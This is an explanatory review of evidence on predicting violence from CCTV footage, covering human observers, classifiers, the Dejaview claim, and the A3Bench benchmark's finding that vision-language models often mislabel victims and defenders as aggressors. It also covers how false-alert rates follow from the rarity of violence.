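In *What happens next?* (2004), Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues showed 100 scenes from British towns and cities to 50 professional observers and 50 novices, who rated them on a six-point scale. Eighteen scenes led to fights or vandalism, 18 closely resembled those but led to no crime, and 64 were ordinary. The participants could tell the scenes that led to crime from the lookalikes, and gestures and body position were particularly useful clues. *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour* (Crundall and Eyre-Jackson, 2015) reports that, across these two types of scene, the professionals were right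 69.5% of the time and the novices 72%.

Crundall and Eyre-Jackson ran a similar experiment with thirty police officers and thirty members of the public. The observers watched ten clips from Nottingham that stopped immediately before a real assault, theft or act of criminal damage, and ten matching clips without a crime. They predicted a crime in 73% of the crime clips and in 35% of the clips without one.

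The police recognised more of the crime clips than the public did, but they were also more likely to predict a crime whatever they were watching. Once the researchers allowed for this, the police were at most slightly better than the public, and only when the screen went black at the end instead of freezing on the last frame. The researchers suggest that officers may have learned to accept false alarms because missing a crime is worse. An officer who receives a software alert may therefore already be inclined to believe it.

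These clips also stopped very late. One ends after a man in black has walked up to a group and pulled his arm back for a punch. An observer who predicts an assault at that point is right, but no guard could act on the prediction in time.

Grant and Williams (2011) got worse results in *The importance of perceiving social contexts when predicting crime and antisocial behaviour*, when they showed 12 CCTV operators and 12 novices 24 scenes, half of which led to an antisocial act. Crundall and Eyre-Jackson report that the operators scored 55.5% and the novices 46.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The more accurate observers noticed how people were standing in relation to each other and worked out who belonged with whom.

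Evidence that experience helps is mixed. *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which operators scored 0.71 on a test of reading body language and laypeople scored 0.72. But Peng, Burling and colleagues (2024), in *Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze of expert and novice*, cite an earlier analysis of their own data in which operators predicted harmful intentions better than novices.

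Peng and colleagues' design is a good model for testing software. Their 36 clips each lasted 16 seconds and stopped before any violence. Nine were followed by fights, and the others showed confrontations that did not turn violent, playful behaviour or neutral scenes, matched to the fights by place, time of day and number of people. An observer could not do well just by noticing that people were angry or close together.

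Careful judgement also takes time. The University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events* describes a study in which operators watched a scene for longer to resolve ambiguity before deciding. Waiting may make them more accurate, but it leaves less time to respond before an attack starts.

### A classifier trained on the seconds before violence

The best published result for software looks much better than the results for people. Penchala and colleagues, at the University of Alabama, took videos from XD-Violence, the collection of films and online footage, and removed the violent incidents. They kept 443 clips that showed either the moments before an incident or normal behaviour, and trained a classifier to label each one "normal" or "risky". The classifier used up to about four seconds of each clip, and combined the face of the largest person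 in the picture, the sound, and the speed and acceleration of people's joints.

On 91 test clips, the system was right 91% of the time, with an AUC of 0.964. It flagged 59 of the 62 risky clips. The published precision and recall imply that it also flagged 5 of the 29 normal ones, or about 17%. A version that used only joint movement caught 58 risky clips but wrongly flagged 12 normal ones.

This is evidence that the seconds before violence often look and sound different from calm footage. It's weaker evidence that software can tell which tense scenes will turn violent, because of how the researchers labelled the clips. Annotators rated each clip by what they saw and heard. They rated it "no risk" if people seemed calm, kept a normal distance and did not shout. People approaching each other could make a clip "low risk", and raised voices and shrinking distance could make it "medium". The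 researchers then merged the low, medium and high ratings into one "risky" category.

The normal clips were therefore calm by definition, which excludes loud arguments that end with both people walking away. An early-warning system would make mistakes most often on arguments like these. Peng and colleagues' confrontation and playful clips would have tested how the system handles such cases. Penchala and colleagues also report no lead times, and they used a fixed threshold of 0.5 without setting a false-alarm rate.

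The films in the collection raise another doubt. A director may build up to a fight with close-ups and music, and a classifier that uses faces and sound could learn those conventions, which don't appear in footage from a station camera.

### Signs of violence or signs of the video

Ganesh originally set out to test whether detailed information about body joints helps software recognise violence earlier, and found a way to measure how much of a detector's score comes from the kind of video it analyses.

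The simplest version used only the boxes that a detector draws around people. For each frame, the program calculated seven numbers:

- the number of people being tracked
- the smallest distance between any two of them
- the average distance between them
- the approach rate, meaning how fast the gap between two people is shrinking
- the alignment, meaning how directly one person is moving towards another
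- the overlap between two people's boxes, as a rough sign of contact
- the relative speed of two people

For the last four, it kept only the highest value in the frame. It also divided distances and speeds by people's height, so that zooming the camera would not change them.

Ganesh compared these box measurements with several versions based on joints. One replaced each box measurement with its closest equivalent for joints. Another added four more measurements, including the distance from one person's wrist to the other's head. A third used only those four. The videos, tracker and training stayed the same.

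The violent sample had only 15 videos, which were all the UCF-Crime test videos labelled abuse, arrest, assault or fighting. The normal sample had 150. Ganesh scored each version twice, once with a simple classifier that received a summary of the whole video and once with a small detection network that used only past frames.

| What the software received | AUC, simple classifier | AUC, detection network |
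|---|---|---|
| Seven box measurements | 0.724 | 0.684 |
| Seven joint measurements | 0.580 | 0.604 |
| Seven joint measurements plus four more | 0.624 | 0.632 |
| Only the four extra joint measurements | 0.643 | 0.597 |

A small network that learned directly from the raw joints scored 0.631. None of the joint versions beat the boxes, and the boxes were not very good either. With so few violent videos, most of the differences could be due to chance, and Ganesh does not conclude that joints are useless. The comparison left out large pose networks, which might have extracted more information from the joints.

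Two of the 15 violent videos never produced a tracked pair of people, so measurements between people were impossible.

Ganesh then used a general-purpose image model to convert pictures into numbers for the detection network. Pictures cropped to the tracked people raised the AUC to 0.892, and whole frames raised it to 0.907. On XD-Violence, with 137 violent and 299 normal videos, the boxes scored 0.829, the cropped pictures 0.924 and the whole frames 0.959. Cropping clearly gave worse results than whole frames on the larger dataset, which is odd because focusing on the people involved should make violence easier to recognise.

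To find out why, Ganesh cut off every violent video at its onset and kept the label "violent". The software now had to separate violent from normal videos without any footage of the violence. The formula for how much of its ability survived is:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{pre}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

Here $\text{AUC}_{\text{pre}}$ is the score on footage from before the onset and $\text{AUC}_{\text{full}}$ is the score on whole videos. Subtracting 0.5 removes the score expected from guessing. If a detector scores 0.8 on whole videos and 0.7 on footage from before the onset, it retains 0.2 out of 0.3, or 67%. A detector that relied entirely on the violence would retain about 0%.

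Cutting only the violent videos would have made them shorter, and software could have used the length as a clue. Ganesh therefore cut the normal videos to similar lengths. This mattered a lot, as it lowered one result on XD-Violence from 98% to 70%. These are the figures after the correction:

| What the software received | UCF-Crime, simple classifier | UCF-Crime, detection network | XD-Violence, simple classifier | XD-Violence, detection network |
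|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven box measurements | 79% | 84% | 46% | 39% |
| Pictures of the tracked people | 82% | 70% | 57% | 50% |
| Whole frames | 91% | 83% | 70% | 71% |

Between 39% and 91% of the separation was therefore already present before any violence began. Ganesh looked at the footage and found simpler explanations than anticipation in some of it. In one fighting video, everything before the onset is an editorial title card that names the video's content. In an assault video, a website's watermark appears on every frame of a peaceful 39-second opening. The normal surveillance videos have neither. Software that learns to associate watermarks with violence will do well on the benchmark, but that association won't help it predict attacks at a station.

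Title cards and watermarks can't explain everything, because the box measurements contain no information about watermarks and still retained 39% to 84%. Ganesh suggests that violent and normal videos may also differ in viewpoint, resolution, compression and type of scene.

Some of the early signal may be legitimate. People argue, square up and walk quickly towards each other before a fight, and an early detector should use those signs. The test cannot separate these signs from clues about where a video came from. Ganesh suspects much of the signal is not real warning, because most of the openings inspected showed no visible build-up and seven crude measurements retained a share similar to that of large image models.

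The test also depends on annotators marking the onset correctly. Ganesh checked ten videos with very little footage before the marked onset and found one in which the fight had already started. Because the results differ so much between the two datasets, the percentages should not be applied to other footage. XD-Violence matches the backgrounds of violent and non-violent videos, which probably explains its lower figures. Penchala and colleagues used the same collection, so some of their 91% accuracy could also come from differences in how the videos were made.

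In *Latent Clarity*, Ibn Samad (2026) found a similar problem by varying how long before the event the footage ended. The software sorted short clips from 561 UCF-Crime videos into 14 categories, such as robbery, explosion and normal. It was right 31.9% of the time when the clips ended at the onset of the event and 33.5% when they ended five seconds earlier, compared with about 7% for random guessing. If the software were detecting signs of the coming event, its accuracy should have fallen when the clips ended earlier. Ibn Samad attributes the result to the location, since a grocery aisle or petrol station suggests what kind of crime is likely.

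Ibn Samad then used a filter to keep only stretches of footage in which people or objects moved in ways the software classed as unusual. Half a second before the onset, predicting the next movements raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over a control that used only the earlier frames. The gain was 2.6 points at two seconds. No stretch passed the filter at three seconds, but this result is not very informative because the filter's definition of ordinary movement came from footage at least three seconds before the onset.

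All of those videos contained a crime or accident, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate for ordinary footage. The clearest gain came half a second before a punch, which is too little time for an operator to read the alert, let alone send anyone.

### The 82.8% reported for Dejaview

A much more impressive figure comes from Dejaview, a system developed by South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI). The headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Researchers build AI-powered security systems that predict criminal behavior* gives the figure as "82.8% accuracy in predicting felonies with CCTV monitoring".

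According to ETRI's own account from August 2024, the Telecommunications Technology Association tested Dejaview's "predictive crime map" of Seocho, a district of Seoul, and measured its "crime prediction performance" at 82.8%. The figure therefore concerns places and times, not whether software can tell from someone's behaviour that they are about to attack.

ETRI built the map from 32,656 items covering three years from 2018. ETRI's English text describes them as CCTV footage, but Park's *Seocho-gu, the Nation's First to Use 'Predictive Crime Map' for Targeted Prevention* describes them as incident records sorted by date, time, place and type. They include traffic accidents and fires as well as violent crimes. The map uses darker colours for areas with many past incidents. If a street has had ten thefts at around 11 p.m., operators watch the people walking there at that hour.

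This is place-based prediction combined with camera surveillance. It could still be useful, because each operator in Seocho had about 650 cameras to monitor and could not watch them all. But a woman on a street marked in a dark colour gets more attention only because of where she is.

ETRI does not explain what "performance" means, so the figure is hard to interpret. It might be the share of later crimes that happened in areas marked as high risk, which would depend on how much of the district the map marked. Marking 80% of the district would capture about 80% of crimes scattered at random. The figure might instead be the share of all places and hours that the map classified correctly. A map that never predicted crime would then score very well, because most streets have no crime in most hours.

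Another part of Dejaview compares live footage with past crimes and calculates a risk for the current scene. A separate tool uses movement patterns to estimate the risk that people already considered high risk will reoffend. ETRI gives no accuracy figure for either. ETRI planned to bring Dejaview to market at the end of 2025.

In the developers' early examples, a person would have to do little to be flagged. Park's *Seocho-gu, the First in the Nation to Use Crime Prediction AI* (January 2020) described an alarm going off at 2 a.m. for a man in a secluded alley who had not done anything. Hwang's *Tracking Electronic Ankle Bracelets with CCTV* described a man and a woman walking some distance apart, in the early hours, in an area with a history of violent crime. The system was supposed to rate the risk as very high.

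An alert like that could protect the woman on the platform by drawing attention to the man before she had to push him. It would also go off for a great many men who were just walking home behind someone.

### The same signs in a frightened person

Even a perfect warning that two people are about to fight would not identify the attacker. Most of the signs researchers use describe the pair or the whole scene.

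The approach rate shows this most clearly. Leaving out the adjustment for height, it is the change in the distance $d$ between two people, with the sign reversed:

$$\text{approach rate} = -\frac{\Delta d}{\Delta t}$$

The approach rate is the same, 1.5 metres per second, whether the man walks towards the woman while she stands still or she runs towards the only exit while he blocks it.

The approach rate may not reveal that someone is being followed. If the woman walks away at 1.5 metres per second and the man follows at the same speed, the distance between them stays constant and the approach rate is zero. When she stops and turns to face him, the rate jumps to 1.5 metres per second, so her action triggers the warning sign while he keeps walking as before.

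The other box measurements have the same weakness. Two boxes overlap whether she is grabbing him or he is grabbing her. Alignment depends on which way a person is moving, but Ganesh's program keeps only the highest value in the frame and doesn't record whose it was.

Raised arms are just as ambiguous, because people lift them to hit someone, to protect their face or to keep someone at a distance. One of Ganesh's joint measurements is how far a wrist extends towards the other person, and a woman holding a man off at arm's length would score high. Penchala and colleagues' labelling rules put a clip in the highest risk group if it shows a "striking posture" or "weapon handling" before the incident. A woman who has backed against a wall and picked up a bottle could meet both descriptions.

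Penchala and colleagues' classifier would not distinguish her from the man either. It combines everyone's movements into averages and maximums, which don't depend on who made which movement. It examines the face of only the largest person in the picture, who may just be the one nearest the camera. Fear on her face or anger on his could help to get the clip labelled "risky".

Marking when violence starts creates a further problem, because the law sometimes allows a person to strike first in self-defence. If the woman shoves the man before he touches her, annotators may reasonably mark her shove as the start. Software that sent an alert two seconds earlier would then have correctly predicted an act that may be lawful.

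Developers could keep more of the information they now discard, such as each person's speed towards the other. This would show that the man closed the distance while the woman stood still, but it would show the same thing if he were hurrying over to return her phone.

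## Telling the attacker from the person defending

An alert that identified the attacker would be far more useful than one that only reported a push. Software would need evidence on each element of self-defence to identify the attacker, and cameras record some elements much better than others.

### What a camera records of each element

| Element | Footage can show | Footage can only suggest | Footage cannot show |
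|---|---|---|---|
| There is an attack | Blows, grabs, a chase, a weapon in someone's hand | A threat, from how someone stands or blocks the way | Words, if the camera is silent; whether someone agreed to be touched |
| The attack is unlawful | A guard's or officer's uniform | That an arrest is in progress | Whether the guard had legal grounds for it |
| It is under way or about to happen | Pauses between blows; a man lying down or walking away | That he is about to attack again | His intentions |
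| Force is necessary | Exits, and people nearby who could help | Whether she could have reached an exit safely | Whether she knew the exit was there |
| Force is proportionate | The number of blows, where they land, any object used | How hard the blows were | What he would have done if she had not hit him |
| The defender's belief | Nothing directly | Fear, from flinching or backing away | What she believed, and what she knew about his past |
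| Who started it | The first contact in the picture | Who was seeking a confrontation | Anything before the recording or outside the frame |

Even what footage can show depends on a good view, because a camera flattens the scene. *Human Activity Recognition* (Schabacher and Spallinger, 2025), a study of the Mannheim police's behaviour detection, describes an alert labelled "Punch" for a nursery teacher who was pointing at something. Her arm and a child's head overlapped in the picture, although the child was standing some distance away. A human could see the mistake immediately, but a similar mistake would be harder to see if two adults were arguing and one threw a punch that stopped just short.

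Even a perfect view may not show whether someone consented to being touched. The Mannheim software has also flagged hugs as strangling, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police*. Markus Müller, of the Fraunhofer research organisation that develops the software, said this was not necessarily a mistake, because a stranger might hug someone from behind against their will. An unwanted hug can be an attack, so a woman who elbows the man behind her could be fighting off an assault or overreacting to a friend's joke, and the footage might look the same. Müller's solution is for a police officer to look at the scene and decide, but the officer would see the same footage, without sound.

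Officers can sometimes fill in missing context later by reviewing recordings. Mannheim keeps its recordings for at least 72 hours, so an officer there could check whether a man had been following a woman before she shoved him.

People who know an area sometimes have information that no recording contains. The head of the Mannheim police project told Schabacher and Spallinger that officers on patrol notice people who behave unusually, and that the algorithms are meant to reproduce this. Schabacher and Spallinger doubt that the algorithms can, because what an officer notices depends on training, experience, and knowing the place, the people there and what has happened before. An officer who had taken a statement from the woman last month about the man's threats would interpret her shove very differently from a program that had only the angle of her arm.

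### A test of who did what to whom

Vision-language models could in principle use more of the evidence in the table than older detectors, because they can describe objects, exits and the order of events. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models can at least tell who is attacking whom.

The researchers, at the University of Central Florida, needed new labels for this. They compared their dataset with 11 earlier ones on violence, aggression and crime, including UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and RWF-2000. None of the earlier datasets labels people as aggressors, victims and bystanders. VELOCITI, a general video dataset in the same comparison, labels who does what to whom in 864 videos, but it is not about aggression.

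A3Bench has 2,683 clips from social media, UCF-Crime and RWF-2000, averaging 5.75 seconds. Of these, 2,234 show aggression and 449 do not. Four annotators recorded the type of aggressive action, the setting, and a short description of the aggressor, the victim and any bystanders. They described people mainly by their clothing, such as "person in a dark jacket", and avoided details like race and age.

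The team turned these notes into 15,004 multiple-choice questions at three levels. Basic questions ask for one fact, such as who the aggressor is. Compound questions ask for two facts, such as the action and the person who did it. Detailed questions ask who did what to whom. Each question has between four and eight answers, and many of the wrong ones are written to be tempting. Some swap the aggressor and the victim, and others replace one of them with a bystander.

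Baker and colleagues tested 17 model configurations without training any of them for the task. Some configurations were the same model with different instructions.

| | Basic | Compound | Detailed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the best overall | 51.07% | 46.65% | 35.19% | 46.96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.63% | 39.17% | 33.32% | 41.30% |
| Average of all 17 | 44.11% | 35.51% | 27.29% | 38.28% |
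| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct without the video | 22.66% | 32.45% | 14.29% | 25.07% |

People did far better than the models. In a separate test, 34 participants answered five questions each and got 142 of 170 right (83.5%). With so few answers, the true figure could easily be six points higher or lower, but the gap to the best model is more than 36 points.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they normally received only eight frames from each clip. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct improved to 51.34% with 16 frames, and still scored 40.86% with a single frame from the middle of the clip. One frame cannot show who moved first, so the model must have relied on posture, position and other visual clues, or on the wording of the answers. These clues are weak for telling a defender from an attacker, since the two can look identical at the moment of a blow.

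Some questions described a person and asked the models for that person's role. On average, the models mislabeled 37% of victims and 32% of bystanders as aggressors. Every question had at least four possible answers, so random guessing would probably have mislabeled 25% or less of each group. The averages include a few models that did barely better than guessing, but even the best configuration answered only 58.53% of these questions correctly.

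When a clip had one question about the aggressor and another about the victim, the models answered both correctly in 22% of cases. They identified only the aggressor in 28% and only the victim in 19%. Baker and colleagues suggest that the models treat being involved, close by or visually prominent as a sign of aggression.

If that is right, defenders are more likely to be wrongly flagged than these averages suggest, because a victim who kicks and shoves is more prominent than one who stands still or falls over. The benchmark does not separate victims who fought back from those who didn't, so it can't show how much worse the models do on defenders.

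The models were about equally good at identifying male and female aggressors, but they correctly identified 51.33% of female victims and only 40.13% of male ones. A man defending himself may therefore be less likely than a woman defending herself to be recognised as the person under attack.

**False detection of aggression.** Baker and colleagues also asked four of the stronger models to describe in free-form text how socially appropriate the behaviour in a clip was. Guessing would score 50% on this task.

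| | Right on non-aggressive clips | Right on aggressive clips |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.9% | 89.8% |
| InternVL3-9B | 55.3% | 78.5% |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 60.9% | 78.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 65.5% | 61.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored highest on the main test, wrongly flagged most of the clips that contained no aggression. Yet in the multiple-choice test, most models did better on non-aggressive clips than on aggressive ones. The wording of the question may therefore greatly affect the number of false alerts. A vendor that prompts a model with "Is anyone behaving inappropriately?" could get many more of them than one that includes "no aggressive action is taking place" as a possible answer.

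A3Bench does not cover the strongest models available in December 2026, which may well score much higher. Its only closed commercial model, GPT-5.1, dates from 2025, and most of the others are open models small enough to run on a single graphics card.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models would fix the problem. A version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters scored only three points higher than the smaller one. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which reasons before it answers, scored 39.37%, about eight points below the ordinary version. But instructing InternVL3.5-8B to reason in a structured way raised its score on detailed questions from 28.75% to 40.90%.

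### What the answer key counts as right

A model with a perfect score on A3Bench could still label defenders as aggressors, because the benchmark's annotators could only judge the action in the clip. When they disagreed about who was the aggressor, they settled it by deciding who had initiated the aggressive action and who had received it.

Suppose the man on the platform grabs the woman, she breaks free, and three seconds later he comes at her again and she shoves him. Baker and colleagues cut their source videos into short clips that each centre on one interaction. If a clip began just before the shove, its label could name her as the aggressor and him as the victim, and a model that correctly identified him as the aggressor would then be marked wrong.

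The annotators' agreement does not rule this out. When team members rechecked a random sample of the labels, they disagreed about who was attacking whom in fewer than 5% of cases. This is good evidence that they saw the same things in the same six seconds, but two people who both miss the first grab will also agree. The human score of 83.5% has the same limitation, since it measures how often people chose the answer in the key.

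The annotators also flagged clips in which it was unclear who was attacking whom, and left out any role they could not reliably agree on. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the scenes in which a defender most needs the software to be cautious, and an operator at a station gets alerts for those scenes too. As a result, the benchmark barely tests whether a model can recognise when the footage is insufficient.

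A test built around self-defence would need longer clips and at least two more labels, one for a defender who uses force and one for "cannot tell". It would be especially useful to include pairs of clips that show the same shove, where the man has just attacked the woman in one clip and has done nothing in the other. A model that labelled both clips the same way would be relying on the shove alone.

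Staged footage would make it fairly easy to label who is attacking and who is defending. CRxK, one of the datasets in Baker and colleagues' comparison, contains 3,484 videos of crimes re-enacted in South Korea and filmed from several angles, but its labels cover only the category of crime.

Baker and colleagues describe A3Bench as a way to diagnose models' weaknesses and warn that mistakes in surveillance could be harmful. The models they tested often fail to identify even the visible aggressor. A3Bench can't measure how often any model would correctly identify a person acting in lawful self-defence.

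### Giving a model rules for assigning roles

Baker and colleagues tried to reduce the bias towards "aggressor" with what they call role-graph prompting. They put a set of instructions in front of each question, which takes the model through five steps:

1. List everyone in the video.
2. Decide whether each person is in physical contact with someone else. Anyone who is not is a bystander.
3. For everyone else, decide whether they are delivering the aggressive act or receiving it.
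4. Call the person who delivers it the aggressor and the person who receives it the victim.
5. Use the movements of both to name the action, such as a punch or a shove.

Five of the six models they tried it on improved.

| | Usual instructions | Role-graph prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-9B | 43.16% | 50.28% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 46.96% | 50.65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct | 40.53% | 43.73% |
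| InternVL2.5-8B | 45.77% | 48.15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 37.30% | 38.31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.30% | 40.49% |
| Average | 42.50% | 45.26% |

Some of the gain may have come from better reasoning about who was doing what, but some may have come from telling the models how the annotators defined an aggressor. The definition would help the models match the annotators' labels without making them any better at interpreting a fight.

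These rules could make matters worse for a defender. The instructions give throwing a punch, grabbing and pushing as examples of delivering an aggressive act, with no exception for self-defence. They make the woman who shoves her attacker the aggressor and him the victim. They also class him as a bystander while he follows and threatens her without touching her. A model that followed the instructions perfectly would make this wrong-person error every time, while one that followed them less closely would sometimes get the right answer by accident.

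The rules also assign each person exactly one role. When two people punch each other, each one both delivers and receives blows, so the model has to ignore one or the other for each person.

Developers could instruct the model, without retraining it, to list each person's actions in order, with times, and to state what it cannot determine. An operator who read "he walked towards her, she stepped back twice, she pushed him; earlier events not visible" would have a much fairer account than one who read "aggressor: woman in grey coat". Baker and colleagues did not test instructions like these, and the model might still describe the events wrongly.

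### Mannheim's "defensive posture"

Police in Mannheim use software that is supposed to recognise aggressive and defensive postures as well as punches, kicks, shoves and chokeholds, according to Schwarzbeck (2025), in *Hier wird die Überwachung getestet, die so viele Städte wollen*. The category of defensive postures sounds as if it could help tell a defender from an attacker. In October 2025 the software was analysing footage from 46 of the city's 70 police cameras.

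The "defensive gestures" category does not seem to exist to protect defenders. In June 2024, the head of the project told Schabacher and Spallinger that the algorithm should recognise behaviour that points to a crime, and listed "defensive gestures" alongside hitting, kicking and aggressive gestures. This follows the wording of the state's police law. *Videoüberwachung in Mannheim*, a set of slides by Hauck and Pietsch, a city official and a police director, explains that automatic analysis may only look for patterns of behaviour that point to a criminal offence.

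Defending yourself is not an offence, so the category fits the law only if the software treats the posture as a clue to what someone else is doing. This use is reasonable because a person shielding their head probably has an attacker nearby, even if a pillar hides the attacker or he is too far from the camera for the software to classify his punches. An alert could bring help to the person being attacked.

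A category for defensive body positions would only help if the officer understood that the alert might show someone defending themselves. When the software raises an alert, an alarm sounds and the officer sees the scene that caused it, marked with a yellow rectangle, next to the live picture. The rectangle marks the whole scene, but an officer in a hurry could easily treat whoever is in the middle of it as a suspect. Schwarzbeck reports the category without defining it, so it is unclear which body positions count as defensive and whether the officer sees that word.

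A person's posture also changes during a fight, while their legal role may not. A man who starts a fight will cover his head when his victim hits back, but in English law he does not gain a right to self-defence just because he is losing. A boxer's guard is as useful for attacking as for protecting the face, and many movements that stop an attack, such as a hard shove or a kick, look aggressive. Software that inferred roles from posture would tend to recognise defenders while they were being beaten and stop recognising them once they fought back successfully.

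The training makes it hard for the software to learn to tell an attacker from someone defending themselves. In 2020, the police and Fraunhofer scripted and filmed 136 scenes, 120 of them fights. Police trainers performed punches, knife attacks, and kicks at various angles to various parts of the body, while computer scientists told them how to position themselves and how often to repeat each move. This is a good way to teach the software what a kick looks like from a camera up to 25 metres above the ground, but it doesn't teach the software why someone kicked.

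The software also learns from officers who confirm real alerts in their daily work, according to the interior ministry's reply in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss* (2023). If an officer confirms an alert about a woman who kicked a man to escape his grip, the officer is right, because the police should know about the incident. But unless someone also records who was attacking whom, the software only gets another example of a kick that matters to the police.

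The way the software triggers alerts could also draw attention to the defender. Schabacher and Spallinger explain that it sends a message only when enough "critical" activities build up within a set time. A single punch might not be enough, but if the victim responds with three kicks, the total rises. They do not mention separate totals for each person, so the victim's kicks may count in the same way as the attacker's punch. Fighting back could then bring the police, and the officer could see the victim kicking when the alert arrives.

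### Four hard cases

The role-graph rules are useful for testing role assignment because they are exact enough to apply by hand. In each of these cases, they can produce a different result from the law.

If a man walks quickly towards a woman with his fist drawn back and she shoves him before he can hit her, her shove can be lawful in England, Germany and New York.

Under the role-graph rules, both of them are bystanders until she touches him. Then she is the aggressor and he is the victim. The rules discard the two or three seconds before contact, the most helpful part of the footage. A camera could record his fist, his speed and any steps she took backwards in those seconds, and a human who watched them would probably understand why she shoved him.

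The footage is much less helpful if the attacker walks up with his hands in his pockets and quietly tells the woman that he has a knife. A silent camera then records a calm man and a woman who pushes him for no visible reason. Better software would not solve this, because the evidence is not in the video. The best possible answer would be that she made the first contact for an unknown reason.

**Defending someone else.** The German case of the boxer in the disco car park shows how one person's role can depend on another's. When the man with the knife pushed the boxer's friend backwards, the role-graph rules would have made the man the aggressor and the friend the victim. Then the boxer hit the man from behind. The man was now both delivering an act and receiving one, but he can have only one role. If the model labelled him the victim, the boxer would become the aggressor. This would be very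 likely if the clip began with the boxer's punch.

The woman who rushed at the boxer with her hands stretched out would count as a bystander because she had not touched him yet, and as a victim once he punched her. The court decided the opposite, because the boxer's earlier blows were lawful.

Software would have to follow the same reasoning and identify the attacker in the first confrontation before it labelled anyone in the second. An early mistake, such as missing the knife, could reverse the labels of everyone who joined in later.

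The footage of the passenger tackling the woman on the platform doesn't show whom he thought he was protecting.

Suppose a guard holds a man against a wall, and the man struggles and pushes at the guard's face. The role-graph rules label the guard the aggressor because he is doing the grabbing. But the struggle could look the same whether or not the guard has legal grounds to hold the man. If the guard has just seen the man hit a passenger, the restraint may be lawful and the struggling may not be. If the guard has no legal grounds, the man may be the one acting in self-defence.

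A vision-language model can use a guard's uniform as a visual clue, but a pose pipeline can't. In Mannheim, the software converts people into stick figures to protect their privacy, which removes their faces and clothes, including a guard's uniform. The officer who checks the alert can still see the uniform in the live picture.

A rule that people in uniform are never attackers would prevent many pointless alerts, but it would also hide unlawful violence by guards and police. In May 2022, on a Mannheim square where the police had installed the system, two officers repeatedly punched a 47-year-old man with mental health problems and pinned him to the ground, and he died. Investigators used 120 phone videos and testimony from 91 witnesses to establish how he lost consciousness. AlgorithmWatch reports that local people still disagreed about whether he had had a knife. It is unclear whether the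 behaviour detection was switched on at the time.

Footage is better evidence when a defender keeps using force for too long than it is in the other cases. It can show that the attacker has dropped his weapon or is lying still, that the defender has walked away and come back, and how long any pause lasted. It cannot settle every case, because a man on the ground may be about to get up and attack again.

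Short clips lose this advantage. The boxer returned to one of the men about 22 seconds after first hitting him, nearly four times the length of an average A3Bench clip. The New York police officer who lawfully shot an attacker paused for five seconds before he fired again. A clip that began during the pause would omit the attack and make the officer look guilty from the start, while a clip that ended during it would omit the shots that led to the charge.

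Software would therefore have to update each person's role as a fight goes on. If it labelled the boxer a defender when he hit the man with the knife and never changed the label, it would still label him a defender when he stamped on that man's head.

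## Why rare violence produces mostly false alerts, and how to count errors against defenders

Nobody can mistake a defender for an attacker unless there is a fight. Most alerts would not involve a fight, even if the software made very few mistakes, because nearly all surveillance footage shows people who aren't fighting.

### Working out precision

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Here the evidence is an alert, and the probability is that the footage shows a fight. To apply the rule, divide the footage into short windows of equal length and measure three things:

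- the base rate $\pi$, the share of all windows that show a fight
- the recall $r$, the share of fight windows that trigger an alert
- the false-alarm rate $f$, the share of windows without a fight that trigger an alert anyway

Correct alerts then make up a share $r\pi$ of all windows, and false alerts make up a share $f(1-\pi)$. Precision is the correct alerts divided by all alerts:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

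The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false. In the transport operator's test of 1,000 clips, 60 of the 950 non-violent clips triggered an alert, so the false-alarm rate was 6.3%. But those 60 clips made up 60% of the 100 alerts. If only one clip in 1,000 had shown violence, the same software's precision (the share of its alerts that were correct) would have been about 1.3% instead of 40%.

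Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges the formula to show how good a tool must be. The likelihood ratio, $r/f$, is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a real case than a harmless one. For at least half of all flags to be right, it must satisfy:

$$\frac{r}{f} \ge \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Pollanen examines the scores that American courts use to judge whether a defendant will commit a violent crime before trial. If 3% of defendants do, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 for half of its positive predictions to be correct. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. Fights take up far less than 3% of a typical camera's footage, so violence detectors need a much higher ratio for half of their alerts to be correct.

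### Thirty cameras for one day

In a hypothetical example, a station has thirty cameras, and its software scores footage in 10-second windows. Each camera produces 8,640 windows a day, which makes 259,200 in total. Two fights happen that day, each within a single window.

If the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the software sends about 259 false alerts. If its recall is 90%, it sends an average of 1.8 true ones. Precision is 1.8 divided by 261, or about 0.7%, so staff receive about 145 alerts for every fight the software finds.

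Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, leaves about 26 false alerts a day and raises precision to about 6.5%. For half the alerts to be right, the software could send only 1.8 false alerts a day across all thirty cameras, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 130,000.

A vendor could still advertise this software as "99.9% accurate". A program that never sent an alert would be even more accurate, with only two windows wrong. A false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret without the length of the window. If the 0.1% rate applied to one-second windows, the station would get ten times as many false alerts.

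The example is simplified. A system could flag a minute-long hug in six windows in a row, and many systems would merge those into one alert. Where counts from working camera systems exist, they are a better guide than this arithmetic.

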